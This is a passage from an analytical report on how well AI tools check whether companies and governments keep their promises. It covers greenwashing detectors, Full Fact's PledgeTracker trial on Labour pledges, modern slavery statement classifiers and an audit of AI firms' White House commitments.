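Kaoukis and colleagues tested the system on two sets of claims. The first came from GreenClaims, the only public dataset of greenwashing cases they could find. Its 91 claims have verdicts drawn from news sources and regulatory records, but only 51 could be used because the others lacked available matching ESG reports. The second set has 620 claims generated by a language model. The table compares the hybrid with the same language model working from memory. Both had worked examples in their instructions.

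| Claims | System | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 51 real cases | Model alone | 16 | 0 | 35 |
| 51 real cases | Hybrid | 36 | 3 | 12 |
| 620 generated claims | Model alone | 114 | 7 | 499 |
| 620 generated claims | Hybrid | 388 | 75 | 157 |

With evidence, the system answered far more often but somewhat less accurately. The result on real cases, 36 right out of 39, is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%. On the generated claims, a system that always answered "not greenwashing" would have been right 395 times, slightly more than the hybrid, but wrong 225 times, compared with 75 for the hybrid. Only 9% of the studies that Calamai and colleagues reviewed compared a system with such a baseline, either random guessing or always giving the most common answer.

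The 620 claims are also weaker evidence than one would expect from so many. The researchers gave a language model news articles about the companies and asked it to write some claims that were true and others that the articles refuted. The same model then labelled each claim and used the article to justify the label. If it misread an article, EmeraldMind could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

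Even if every label is right, the "greenwashing" claims are falsehoods that a model made up, whereas real greenwashing is often literally true. Kaoukis and colleagues give the example of a company that presents compliance with the law as an environmental benefit of its product. A good score on the generated claims therefore shows that the system, using only company reports, can often distinguish statements that agree with press coverage from statements that contradict it, but it does not show how well the system would handle a carefully worded advertisement.

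Kaoukis and colleagues also used a language model to rank the systems' explanations. When given no worked examples, the graph version was right in 94% of the real cases it answered and the text version in 82%. But the language model ranked the text version's explanation first in 38 of the 51 cases and the graph version's in only 12. A convincing explanation can accompany a wrong verdict, which matters if a human reviewer reads the explanation without checking the evidence.

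### DeepGreen

*DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) processed 9,369 annual reports from 3,123 Chinese listed companies outside the financial sector, covering 2021 to 2023. The experiments cost less than $300. The software splits the environmental section of each report into words, and a language model picks out the green ones. The model then classifies each green word, based on its context, as describing a substantive improvement or only making a symbolic statement. The company's score is the substantive share of its green words. If 30 of 40 are substantive, it scores 0.75.

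The researchers validated each stage on small random samples, not on all 9,369 reports. Students with financial backgrounds labelled 100 words for the first stage and 500 words in context for the second, and their labels served as the correct answers. The second stage reached an F1 of about 90% when the model could retrieve extra information from the internet. Giving it longer passages from the report barely helped, and its most confident answers became less reliable. The F1 score shows that the model and the students usually agreed on whether a statement was substantive, but it doesn't measure whether the company had done what it described.

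To measure conduct, Xu and colleagues used the environmental score from Huazheng, a provider of ESG ratings. They classed a company as greenwashing if its share of substantive disclosure was above average but its environmental score was below its industry's average. DeepGreen therefore finds companies that describe concrete measures but have poor ratings. It can never flag a company that publishes only slogans, because such a company's share of substantive disclosure is zero.

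The companies that Xu and colleagues flagged for greenwashing were more likely to have received environmental penalties. This is better support than most greenwashing detectors have, because a penalty is an official act rather than the company's own account of itself. But a poor environmental rating is half of the study's definition of greenwashing, and companies with poor ratings may be fined more often whatever they say in their reports. The study's main control variables, such as debt and profitability, do not include the rating. Xu and colleagues ran several further statistical tests to support a causal link, but comparing poorly rated companies that disclose substantively with those that don't would answer the objection more directly.

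### Why ESG ratings are a poor answer key

Many studies besides DeepGreen use ESG ratings as their measure of conduct, but the agencies that issue the ratings often disagree. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* reports that credit ratings from different agencies correlate at nearly 0.99, while ESG ratings often correlate below 0.60. Sun and colleagues attribute the differences to the agencies' choice of indicators, weights and data. Xu and colleagues nonetheless consider the agencies relatively reliable judges of companies' actual performance. Citing a 2022 study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, they warn only that the agencies' criteria for rating disclosure may not match what a researcher wants to measure.

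A correlation of 0.60 between two agencies' scores would make a large difference to a system like DeepGreen, which only classifies companies as above or below average. If the scores are normally distributed, the agencies will put about 30% of companies on opposite sides of the average, compared with about 5% at a correlation of 0.99. Changing the agency could therefore change the measure of conduct for nearly a third of the companies, even though none of them had behaved differently.

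Rating firms may also reward the statements that an auditor wants to test. Several studies in Calamai and colleagues' review found that companies that publish more ESG text, or write it in more complex language, tend to have higher ratings. Better companies may have more to report, but if analysts reward disclosure itself, a company can improve its measured conduct by writing more, which will shrink the gap between its words and its rating. This would be a problem even if rating firms had no conflicts of interest.

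### Checking a company against its own reports

EmeraldMind avoids ratings, but its evidence comes entirely from companies' own ESG reports. It can catch an advertisement that exaggerates what the company reported, such as one claiming a 30% cut in emissions when the report says 12%. But if the report also says 30% and the true figure is 12%, the system will confirm a false claim. Some companies falsify their figures, and Calamai and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a prominent example.

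Commercial databases don't necessarily solve this problem, because some of their emissions figures come from the companies and others are estimates. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) warns that its emissions data, from the financial-data provider LSEG, do not fully record which figures companies reported and which were estimated. The data also lack original publication dates and earlier versions, so a researcher can't tell what anyone knew when a company made its claim.

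Financing records come from outside a company's publicity and can provide direct evidence of whether it is keeping a promise. Bank.Green, a group that campaigns against bank lending to fossil-fuel companies, is developing a tool that compares banks' policies with their financing. Gottlieb (2025) explains in *Watchtower* that if a bank has pledged to exclude clients that are expanding coal, oil or gas production, the tool can check whether companies the bank finances are doing so. It reports mismatches as potential breaches and links to the policy and the data. A mismatch may not be an actual breach, since these policies often contain exceptions and thresholds. The tool will also archive old versions of each policy so that users can see when a bank weakens one.

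Watchtower's data come partly from other groups critical of fossil-fuel finance, and Gottlieb gives no figures on how many of its flags have proved correct. But a loan is a specific transaction that a bank can confirm or dispute, so the comparison is much easier to check than one based on an ESG rating.

Lobbying records can show whether a company that says it supports climate action is opposing climate laws. The website LobbyMap collects evidence of companies' positions on climate policies, and researchers have used this evidence to train models to find these positions in company documents. The models scored between 31% and 57%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked them. The researchers suggested that a company with mixed positions may be greenwashing, but they did not test this. A company could also support a carbon tax in general but honestly object to a particular bill.

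Other outside evidence has different gaps. Regulators' penalties and advertising rulings are reliable when they exist, but regulators inspect only some companies and pursue only some violations. A satellite can detect a large methane leak that an operator has not reported, but it can't show whether a company buys renewable electricity or treats its suppliers fairly. So an auditor needs to choose the evidence separately for each promise.

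News coverage reaches more subjects but is harder to interpret. In *Detecting Greenwashing in ESG Disclosure*, Davidescu, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared the sustainability reports of 204 large firms in Central and Eastern Europe with media coverage. They built an index from differences in tone, vocabulary and topic, and concluded that greenwashing was moderate but widespread. But a company's report can differ from its press coverage without being misleading, because journalists choose stories for their own reasons. Larger firms' reports matched the coverage more closely, which may mean that larger firms are more honest or that newspapers repeat more of their announcements.

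AI agents that search the web could bring these sources together. *An LLM-based agentic system for greenwashing detection* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does this and rates each company on seven indicators of greenwashing risk. It shows the ratings on a dashboard rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict, so users can see which kind of risk a company presents. But a web search also returns the company's own website and press releases, and articles based on them. Ten articles that repeat one press release provide only one piece of evidence, which comes from the company. An auditor who uses such a system should trace each fact to its original source before counting it as independent evidence.

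## How well can AI track political promises?

AI systems can find much of the news relevant to a political promise, but the fact-checkers who use one such system still decide for themselves whether the government kept it. Better search would not remove the need for judgment, because many promises are too vague to rate and governments sometimes have a good excuse for breaking a promise.

Unlike most factual claims, a promise can change status as new evidence arrives. *PLEDGETRACKER* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a minister who promises 100 new schools by 2027, where the evidence will come in parts. The paper notes that progress can also reverse, as when a country leaves an international agreement and later rejoins it. A single article is therefore rarely enough to judge whether a promise has been kept. The paper's software, PledgeTracker, produces a dated timeline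 of events and leaves that judgment to the reader.

### How PledgeTracker works

The user enters a promise, who made it and when, and the period to search. Chen and colleagues' main example is "We will ban trail hunting", from the Labour Party's manifesto for the British general election of July 2024, which Labour won. In trail hunting, hounds follow a scent laid in advance, but campaigners say the practice provides cover for illegal fox hunting.

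The first module retrieves evidence. It searches Google for the promise with its speaker and date, then for key phrases such as "trail hunting". A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes made-up documents of the kind that might report progress, and the software looks for similar sentences in the pages it has found. For each of the best matches, the model writes a follow-up question, such as whether Labour plans a central mechanism for reporting animal welfare offences, and the software searches for that too. This second round can find pages that are relevant to the promise but don't mention it.

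The second module builds the timeline. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reads each page and lists relevant events with their dates. If an article published on 8 July describes something that happened "two days ago", the model should enter 6 July. A fixed rule converts vaguer dates to exact ones, so "Autumn 2023" becomes 1 September 2023. One event in the hunting pledge's timeline is the rejection of a petition because a similar one already existed.

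The third module uses GPT-4o to filter the events, keeping those that show progress, or a lack of it, and dropping those that only give background. For example, it should drop a report that critics call trail hunting a "smokescreen", because that describes no action by the government. Timelines need this filter because professional fact-checkers who reviewed 1,559 unfiltered events for 50 Labour pledges found only 27% useful.

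### The trial with Full Fact

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used PledgeTracker to monitor 68 Labour pledges from June to September 2025, with each search covering the previous seven days. Two fact-checkers judged 513 events, including those that PledgeTracker's filter had rejected, and found 152 useful. The filter had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.64, which implies that it kept 110 events, 84 of them useful, and rejected 68 other useful ones. Keeping all 513 events would have given an F1 of 0.46, so the filter helped, but a fact-checker who relied on it would have missed nearly half of the useful events.

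Even the recall of 0.55 is probably too high for the whole system. The fact-checkers judged only events that PledgeTracker had already extracted, so events that its search never found did not count as misses.

The balance of errors also changed between tests. In an earlier test on 361 events, the GPT-4o filter had almost the same F1 (0.63), but its precision was 0.51 and its recall was 0.84. Chen and colleagues suggest that the later version was more precise because it had more labelled examples, and that its recall fell because a seven-day window contains fewer useful events. An F1 of about 0.64 can describe a filter that shows users many irrelevant events or one that leaves out many useful ones.

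Chen and colleagues also compared PledgeTracker's search with two ordinary tools on 13 monitoring requests. The fact-checkers judged which of the returned links were useful.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PledgeTracker | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Google Search | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o failed mainly on dates. It returned 61 links, but only one fell within the right week. The comparison somewhat favours PledgeTracker, because the researchers chose requests for which the fact-checkers had already found at least one useful event in its output. The exact recall figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the three add up to only 0.85 when they should total at least 1 if every useful link came from one of the three tools. That discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between PledgeTracker and the others.

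The two fact-checkers who judged the results co-wrote the paper. They knew the subject well because they were responsible for these pledges in their daily work, but whether an event helps fulfill a promise is partly a matter of opinion. Independent judges would make the scores more convincing.

Some evidence of PledgeTracker's practical value doesn't depend on the scores. The system alerted the fact-checkers to a little-reported High Court ruling against families who had challenged the new tax on private school fees. The ruling didn't change the verdict on Labour's pledge, but the fact-checkers corrected Full Fact's page, which still described the case as under way. They also found that the system's event descriptions sometimes contradicted the source. They could catch these errors because every event came with a link to its source.

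JournalismAI's case study *Full Fact* reports that the charity of that name raised its model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, but doesn't define accuracy. Early on, the software had trouble judging scale and treated a county council's hiring of 17 teachers as progress on a national education pledge. Full Fact's senior data scientist, David Corney, says the charity doesn't use AI for the fact-checking itself because "it's not very good at that". Staff review everything the software produces before publication.

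PledgeTracker's models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a system built on current ones might do much better. More recent studies have mostly tested a related task, placing parties on policy scales. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) compared models' placements with expert surveys on six policy dimensions, including immigration and the environment. The correlations typically ranged from 0.87 to 0.92, about what you would expect between two expert surveys.

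*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) used a panel of models to score environmental positions in manifestos for the 2024 European Parliament election. The models rated parties as greener than experts did, and the researchers interpret this gap as the difference between what parties promise and how they govern. But the study doesn't check whether parties did what they said they would do. Parties write manifestos to persuade, so the gap could appear even if they kept every promise.

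### Full Fact's Government Tracker

Full Fact publishes its verdicts in the Government Tracker, which it launched in November 2024. Its staff found nearly 300 measurable pledges in Labour's manifesto and began with those Labour had called its priorities. Organisations that had tried similar projects told Full Fact that the work took too much time to sustain, so the charity wanted software to watch for news.

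People assign the verdicts in Full Fact's Government Tracker. According to the *Government Tracker FAQs*, a fact-checker works out what a fair-minded voter would have understood by the pledge, examines what the government has delivered, and discusses the evidence with at least two senior colleagues before choosing one of seven statuses. If most voters would have read a pledge in one way, Full Fact judges it on that reading, even if ministers later offer another. If the pledge was ambiguous from the start, Full Fact may give no verdict. This approach gives politicians no partial credit for vagueness, so it is stricter than Forethought's idea of averaging a vague promise over its plausible readings.

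The table combines counts from Full Fact's *Our Government Tracker's four months old*, its *Broken promises?* (2025) and its *Government Tracker* list as of early December 2026.

| Status | March 2025 | September 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Achieved | 8 | 17 | 24 |
| Appears on track | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| In progress | 13 | 19 | 23 |
| Appears off track | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Not kept | 0 | 1 | 6 |
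| Unclear or disputed | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait and see | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Total | 51 | 80 | 96 |

Some pledges moved between these columns, which a single verdict would have missed. Full Fact rated the promise not to raise taxes on "working people" as unclear or disputed in September 2025 and as not kept by late 2026. The promise to end the use of hotels for asylum seekers went from "appears off track" to "in progress".

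Evidence that a pledge has been kept can be slow to arrive, as with Labour's pledge to ban trail hunting. In May 2026, Full Fact's *Is the government on track with plans to ban trail hunting?* (2026) rated it "in progress". Ministers had opened a consultation in March, after first saying it would happen in 2025, but had not introduced a bill. The consultation closed in June, according to ShootingUK's *Trail hunting consultation closes 18 June* (2026), and the analysis was still going on in October, according to ShootingUK's *Corvid trap review to report by April 2027* (2026). A timeline would list each of these steps as progress, although none of them bans trail hunting. Labour's manifesto set no deadline, so Full Fact assumes the party meant to deliver the ban by the end of the parliament.

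The number of pledges a government achieves is a poor measure of its performance. Full Fact warns that it began by tracking priorities that Labour was always likely to act on first, and that some pledges were easy to keep. Labour promised to review sentencing and to "set out the path" to higher defence spending, and a government can do both by publishing a document. Labour also delivered the extra two million NHS appointments a year it had promised, but that pledge may have been easier to keep than voters supposed. After a freedom of information request, Full Fact found that the rise was smaller than in the previous year, under the Conservatives.

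### Why some pledges have no verdict

When the tracker had 51 pledges, Full Fact found 12 difficult or impossible to rate. It could give no meaningful verdict on three, and the other nine lacked information about how to measure success. For example, Labour promised to train "thousands more" GPs (family doctors) and midwives without giving a baseline, and to halve serious violent crime without listing the offences that counted. In September 2025 Full Fact was still waiting to judge the crime pledge, since police figures would show at least some trends, but by November 2026 it had moved the pledge to "unclear or disputed".

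AI can help where the problem is scattered information. Full Fact uses Google's Gemini to generate questions about each pledge, partly because experts forget that the public may understand a word such as "inflation" differently. A model can also search departmental documents for a definition that ministers published later. But it can't find a baseline that Labour never chose, and picking one, such as the number of midwives on election day, would replace the party's promise with a different standard.

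Some of the missing facts are also not online. Full Fact has had to contact press offices repeatedly and file freedom of information requests to get them. Software limited to published pages would have had to guess about those pledges or give no verdict.

### Checking ministers' promises against the law

Full Fact looks for any evidence of delivery. A Greek project narrows the question to whether a law contains what ministers said it would. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, call their measure the Political Discrepancy Index. The language model Llama 3.3 compares each promise with the text of the law and chooses one of three labels:

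- *Fulfilled*: the law directly delivers the promise.
- *Deferred*: delivery depends on a later ministerial decision or presidential decree.
- *Contradicted*: exceptions or caveats in the law negate the promise.

The second label is useful because it captures a common way for a promise to stall. A parliament can pass a law that leaves the details to a minister, who may never settle them. One article of a 2021 Greek labour law called for a ministerial decision within six months, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis report that none had appeared by the time of their analysis.

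The results themselves are too few to support general conclusions. The researchers picked three promises for each of three laws.

| Law | Fulfilled | Deferred | Contradicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labour protection (2021) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Public contracts (2016) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Civil protection (2020) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe deferral as a systemic pattern, but it accounts for five of the nine promises they chose by hand. They call the results exploratory and acknowledge that no legal expert has checked the nine labels. They plan to have specialists in each area of law review them.

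The parliamentary transcripts that the researchers collected are from 2025, but the laws are from 2016 to 2021. If the promises came from those transcripts, ministers were describing existing laws, and the index measured whether their descriptions were accurate rather than whether they kept their promises. The three labels also leave no place for a promise that the law doesn't address, so a model that must choose one of them can't abstain.

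Even with perfect labels, this method would test only one stage of delivery. A promise marked "deferred" may have been kept the following year, when a minister issued the missing decision. A promise marked "fulfilled" may have failed because nobody enforced the law. The text of a law is easier to collect than evidence of its effects, so a system that checks only the text will be cheaper and more precise, but it won't show whether the promise was kept in practice.

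### What promise-verification benchmarks measure

Two public benchmarks for "promise verification" assess what companies write in their sustainability reports, not whether they kept their promises. *ML-Promise* (Seki, Shu and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,010 passages in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Annotators recorded whether each passage contains a promise, whether it offers evidence of action, how clearly the evidence supports the promise, and when to check the outcome. The evidence comes from the same report as the promise, so a company that describes its efforts well can receive the best label even if it doesn't keep its promise.

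These benchmarks have no labels for whether a promise was fulfilled, partially fulfilled or broken, although Antonakaki and Ioannidis state that they train models to make that classification. A high score would show that a model can pick out promises and judge how well a company documents them, which is useful for the extraction step of an audit, but not that it can compare those promises with the company's conduct.

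*SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same four questions. The best English entry averaged 0.678 out of 1 across the questions, almost the same as the organisers' baseline of 0.677. No team beat the baseline in Japanese or Korean. The best English scores were 0.82 for spotting a promise, but only 0.67 for judging the clarity of the evidence and 0.58 for judging the timing. Annotators also agreed less on these last two questions, so part of the difficulty lies in the questions. The competition took place in early 2025, and newer models might score higher.

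The label closest to greenwashing, "misleading", applied to only 43 of about 4,300 passages. In one pattern, a company announced a future policy next to unrelated past figures, which made it look as if work had begun. With so few examples, the benchmark can't show how well a model would detect this kind of deception.

### How often parties keep their promises

Political scientists have checked election pledges by hand for decades, and their results are more favourable to parties than public opinion is. In 2024, 75% of Britons thought that elected parties break most or all of their promises, according to Full Fact. But *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, by Thomson, Royed and colleagues, used common definitions to study more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries, and found that many parties that enter government are highly likely to fulfil their pledges. *Party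 Mandates and Democracy*, a 2019 book by Naurin, Royed and Thomson, covers the United States, Canada, Bulgaria and nine countries in Western Europe. It finds that governments act on a majority of pledges in most countries, most of the time. Acting on a pledge can mean less than keeping it in full, so this doesn't show that most voters got everything they were promised.

If parties keep most of their promises, most of the promises that an AI system flags as broken may not be. Full Fact's tracker contains 96 pledges and rates six of them as not kept. At the error rates in the earlier example of 10,000 commitments, a system that assessed these pledges would flag about 14 as broken and be right about roughly five. A newspaper that published all 14 would accuse the government of breaking about nine promises that it had kept or still had time to keep.

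This body of hand-coded pledges could also test AI systems far better than existing benchmarks do. Researchers could give a model the records available at the time and compare its verdicts with the human ones. They would need to exclude later summaries of the research, because a model that had memorised the human verdicts would appear to have judged the evidence itself.

### When breaking a promise is justified

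A party may fail to keep a pledge because it has to share power. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* finds the highest fulfilment rates among parties that govern alone, with or without a majority in parliament. Within coalitions, a party is most likely to keep a pledge if it holds the post of prime minister or its equivalent and if another governing party made a similar pledge. A junior partner may therefore break a promise because it lost a negotiation.

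Bargaining is a weaker excuse for breaking a promise where coalitions are normal. A party that expects to need partners can tell voters which promises it would trade away, and if it presents all of them as certain, voters have some reason to feel misled. An auditor would also want to know whether the party fought for the pledge, but coalition talks are usually private. The written coalition agreement is easier to use because it is a new commitment by the government as a whole, which an auditor can test separately from each party's manifesto.

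New facts can also justify a change of course. A war or a pandemic may make a spending promise harmful to keep. The organisers of the SemEval competition distinguish promises that fail because of unforeseen circumstances from those that were knowingly misleading from the start, though their labels don't record the difference. A useful test is whether the fact was new. A shortfall in public funds is a weak excuse if the party knew about it before the election.

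Some promises are conditional. Labour committed itself to restoring development spending to 0.7% of national income "as soon as fiscal circumstances allow". Full Fact rates this as off track, but the government can argue that circumstances don't yet allow it, and there is no independent measure of when they do. An auditor has to decide whether the condition has been met before it can assess the promise.

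When a leader is replaced, a promise tracker has to decide whether the promises belonged to the leader or the party. In July 2026 Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister and was replaced by Andy Burnham, also of Labour. Full Fact treats the manifesto as the party's, so it continues to track the same pledges. Burnham has said he will work to the 2024 manifesto, but if he drops or changes a pledge, Full Fact will mark the original "not kept" and may track the new version separately. This seems right where people vote for a party on its written programme. A president's personal promise would bind a successor much less, even one from the same party.

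Full Fact rates an abandoned pledge as "not kept" even when the government had a good reason, and explains the reason in the text. This keeps the rating factual, because Full Fact doesn't have to judge which reasons are good enough. But it makes the total number of "not kept" pledges hard to interpret. The first pledge rated "not kept" was a promise to give the National Wealth Fund, a state investment body, £7.3 billion. Full Fact called the failure "something of a technicality" because Labour said it would allocate funds in line with the spirit of the promise. That pledge counts as much in the total as the promise not to raise taxes on working people.

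The automated systems record even less. Neither the Greek labels nor the outcome labels that Kannan and colleagues use for companies include a category for a justified breach. PledgeTracker could make this worse, because its filter removes events that only provide background. A report of a war or a collapse in tax revenue might not mention the pledge, so the filter could remove the fact that explains why the government broke it.

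A tracker could fix this by listing, beside the status, the government's stated reason, the date it gave that reason, and any evidence that it knew the relevant facts when it made the promise. A language model could gather most of this from dated documents. Readers could then distinguish a government that broke a promise but announced and explained the change from one that broke a promise and said nothing until someone asked.

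## Can AI tell whether organisations follow their own codes and pledges?

AI can often tell whether an organisation has published what it was supposed to, but seldom whether it follows its code of ethics or keeps a safety pledge. A government has to pass laws in public, but outsiders mostly can't see whether a company keeps a promise to respect its workers or guard its software against theft. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence of conduct, such as ratings, workforce figures and the company's own reports, each of which limits what the comparison can show.

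### Values and ethical language

Statements of values rarely name specific acts an auditor could check for, so researchers usually compare companies' ethical language with a general measure of their conduct. *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution?* (Lu, 2026) describes one such study, which Lu co-wrote for the *Journal of Management*. The study covered 12,555 firm-years from 1,704 US public companies, or about seven years per company. Disingenuous ethical language reliably predicted worse social performance, but the link was weaker at companies that faced stronger monitoring.

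Lu calls such language "cheap talk" but doesn't explain how the study distinguished disingenuous statements from sincere ones, or what it counted as social performance. If the researchers judged insincerity from the wording alone, they found that certain wording is a warning sign of weak performance. If they called ethical talk insincere whenever it exceeded a company's record, weak performance was already part of the definition, as poor ratings were in DeepGreen.

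*Can We Trust the Trust Words in 10-Ks?* checks only for "trust words", such as "character", "ethics" and "honest", in the part of a US annual filing where managers discuss the company's results. Companies that used these words had lower corporate social responsibility scores, paid higher audit fees and were more likely to receive a comment letter, in which the SEC asks a company to explain or correct something in its filing. The fees and letters are useful evidence because they come from people who examined the company's reporting, though a comment letter is not a finding of misconduct. Companies may also use trust words because they are recovering from a scandal, rather than to hide problems.

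Trust words might therefore help a regulator decide which filings to read first, but they can't support an accusation against any one company. An accusation requires records of specific acts, such as fines and violations. BC and Simpson's *In Companies We Trust* matched trust words with such records from more than 400 federal, state and local agencies between 2010 and 2023. An auditor could compare each violation with what the company's code says on the same subject, but would miss misconduct that no agency pursued.

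A language model should be better than a word count at distinguishing claims about a company's integrity from claims about a pipeline's. *Can Generative AI Help Stakeholders Identify Ethical Firms?* (Peifer and Luo, 2025) tested whether a customised GPT-4 could recognise language about care in corporate responsibility reports. Care is one of the basic concerns in a psychological theory of morality. The comparison with human coders gave mixed results. Newer models may well agree with people more often, but even perfect agreement would only show how a company's leaders describe the company.

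Employees know more about whether a company respects its staff or welcomes criticism than can be learned from its reports. A model could sort public reviews by current and former employees according to the company's stated values, and show which values reviewers praise the company for upholding and which they say managers ignore. But people choose whether to post reviews, so those who do may be angrier than their colleagues, or happier if the company encouraged them to write. Much of this bias would affect what reviewers say about all the values alike, so reviews are better for comparing one value with another than for judging the company overall. Staff emails would reveal more, but reading them would mean monitoring employees who didn't make the company's commitments themselves.

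### Diversity claims

Diversity is easier to check because anyone with the right data can count a company's employees by gender and race. *Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024) compared what US listed companies disclosed about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) with the gender and racial make-up of their workforces, and found significant discrepancies. "Diversity washers", companies that discussed DEI excessively relative to their actual diversity, received better scores from ESG rating agencies.

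That result is another reason not to treat ratings as a measure of conduct, because doing so would count some diversity washers among the best-behaved companies. Companies that used more trust words tended to have lower responsibility scores, while those that talked more about diversity tended to have higher ones. Whether talk appears to predict good or bad behaviour may therefore depend on which words and ratings a researcher picks.

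Even accurate data on a company's current workforce don't show that it broke a commitment. Suppose an engineering firm with few women announces that it wants to hire more. In the first year, it may look like a diversity washer because it often talks about diversity but still employs few women, even if half of its new recruits are women. An auditor would test the commitment by comparing the firm's hiring before and after the announcement. If the firm had instead claimed to be diverse already, the auditor would check its current workforce.

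The figures needed to check a pledge are often private. Large US employers have long reported the race, sex and job category of their staff to the government on a form called EEO-1. Few publish the form voluntarily, according to Columbia Business School's summary of research by Thomas Bourveau, Rachel Flam and Anthony Le. Those that do may have the most flattering numbers, but even their forms showed marked racial and gender inequality in the junior and middle management jobs that lead to senior ones. An AI system that retrieved only a company's overall total could therefore confirm a claim to promote women "at every level" even when the next table in the same document contradicts it.

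### Modern slavery statements

In Australia, companies with revenue above A$100 million must publish a yearly statement on modern slavery, which includes forced labour and human trafficking. The statement must describe the risks in the company's operations and supply chains and what the company is doing about them. Britain and Canada have similar laws, and together companies in the three countries should produce about 21,000 statements a year. The research project WikiRate took more than eight years to annotate 3,500.

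Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (*AIMS.au*, 2025) collected 5,731 Australian statements, containing more than 800,000 sentences, to train software for this work. They turned the law's seven content requirements into eleven questions, such as whether a sentence describes the company's supply chains or explains how the company assesses its own efforts. Hired annotators then spent over a year and a half marking the sentences that answered each question.

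The researchers tested models on 50 further statements that three experts had labelled together. GPT-4o, given instructions but not trained on labelled examples, reached an average F1 of 0.60. The best of the trained models, a version of Llama 3.2 with only 3 billion parameters, reached 0.72. It scored 0.93 at finding the sentence that records the board's approval, but only 0.50 at finding explanations of how a company assesses whether its measures work. Current models may do better, but people found some questions hard too. The hired annotators agreed well on which sentences described supply chains (0.82 out of 1, corrected for chance), but much less on which described action against the risks (0.58).

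These scores measure how well a model finds disclosures. A sentence about factory inspections counts as relevant whether or not anyone inspected a factory. The test also judges companies on topics set by law rather than ones they chose themselves. A company could cover every topic while its suppliers use forced labour. A company that searched thoroughly and reported the forced labour it found might look worse to a casual reader than one that never searched.

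Companies' disclosures also depend on what the law requires. *AIMSCheck* (Bora, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) found a description of slavery risks in 92% of a sample of Australian statements and 96% of a Canadian sample, but in only 55% of a British one. Australian law requires companies to describe these risks, whereas British law only suggests it. The lower British figure is therefore not a sign that companies there face fewer risks or are less concerned about them.

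AIMSCheck also sorts sentences by whether they report something done, something planned or something the company admits it doesn't do. In one statement, a company says that it doesn't train employees on forced labour, that it makes them confirm each year that they follow its code of conduct, and that it intends to offer training in future. A system that only marked all three sentences as relevant to "reducing risk" would give the company credit for training that doesn't exist. Once AIMSCheck has identified the plan, an auditor can look for the training in the next year's statement.

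The software was not very good at this sorting. Bora and colleagues measured it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. It scored 67 out of 100 on British plans and 58 on Canadian ones, and 60 on British admissions of inaction and 68 on Canadian ones. Because plans and admissions are rare, always answering "no" would score almost 50. The researchers used simple tools for this step, including one that classifies verbs by tense, and a current language model would probably do much better. They leave the final decision on compliance to a person.

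People have already checked such plans against later statements. *AIMS.au* cites a 2022 review by Freya Dinshaw and colleagues, in which experts read the statements of 92 Australian organisations. Most did not meet basic reporting requirements, and only a third gave evidence of some effective action. Judging by their later statements, the organisations had left more than half of their earlier promises unfulfilled.

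This is far worse than in Kannan and colleagues' study, where 3.1% of claims were undelivered. Companies may care more about launching a product than about training buyers to recognise forced labour. The two studies may also have treated a company's silence about a promise differently. Kannan and colleagues did not count silence as failure, but a reviewer who expects each statement to report on the previous one's promises might. Readers can't compare such rates without knowing which rule each study used.

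### How AI companies scored on their White House pledges

The same question about silence arises in audits of AI companies. In 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 of them, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model.

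For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for first at 83.3%, and Apple came last at 13.3%. The average was 52.3%. Average scores for each commitment ranged from 92.2% for marking AI-generated images and audio to 16.7% for protecting model weights.

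A company earned a point only if the researchers found evidence in its own public documents that it had done what the indicator described. They did not use news reports, leaks or outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could fully keep the other seven and still score zero on them, as the paper acknowledges.

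The 16.7% for model weights therefore means that the researchers found adequate public evidence for one-sixth of what the companies had promised. The commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points. They earned eight, and 11 companies earned none. Under the rule that missing evidence is not a breach, it is unsettled whether the companies did most of the rest. A company also has an honest reason to keep some details of its security private. Still, each of the three measures had been documented by at least one company, so the silent companies could probably have revealed more without helping thieves.

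The averages also depend on how the researchers handled commitments that didn't apply. A company that made no image or audio models automatically earned most of the points for marking such content, which raised the average for that commitment. The seven companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%. On model weights, by contrast, firms that largely don't develop models could score zero, although the researchers say the commitment made little sense for such firms. Leaving out inapplicable indicators would have been fairer to both groups.

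A company can also earn a point it may not deserve. Meta received one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. The share of promises kept could therefore be lower than the overall average of 52.3%, and the remaining 47.7% were not necessarily broken.

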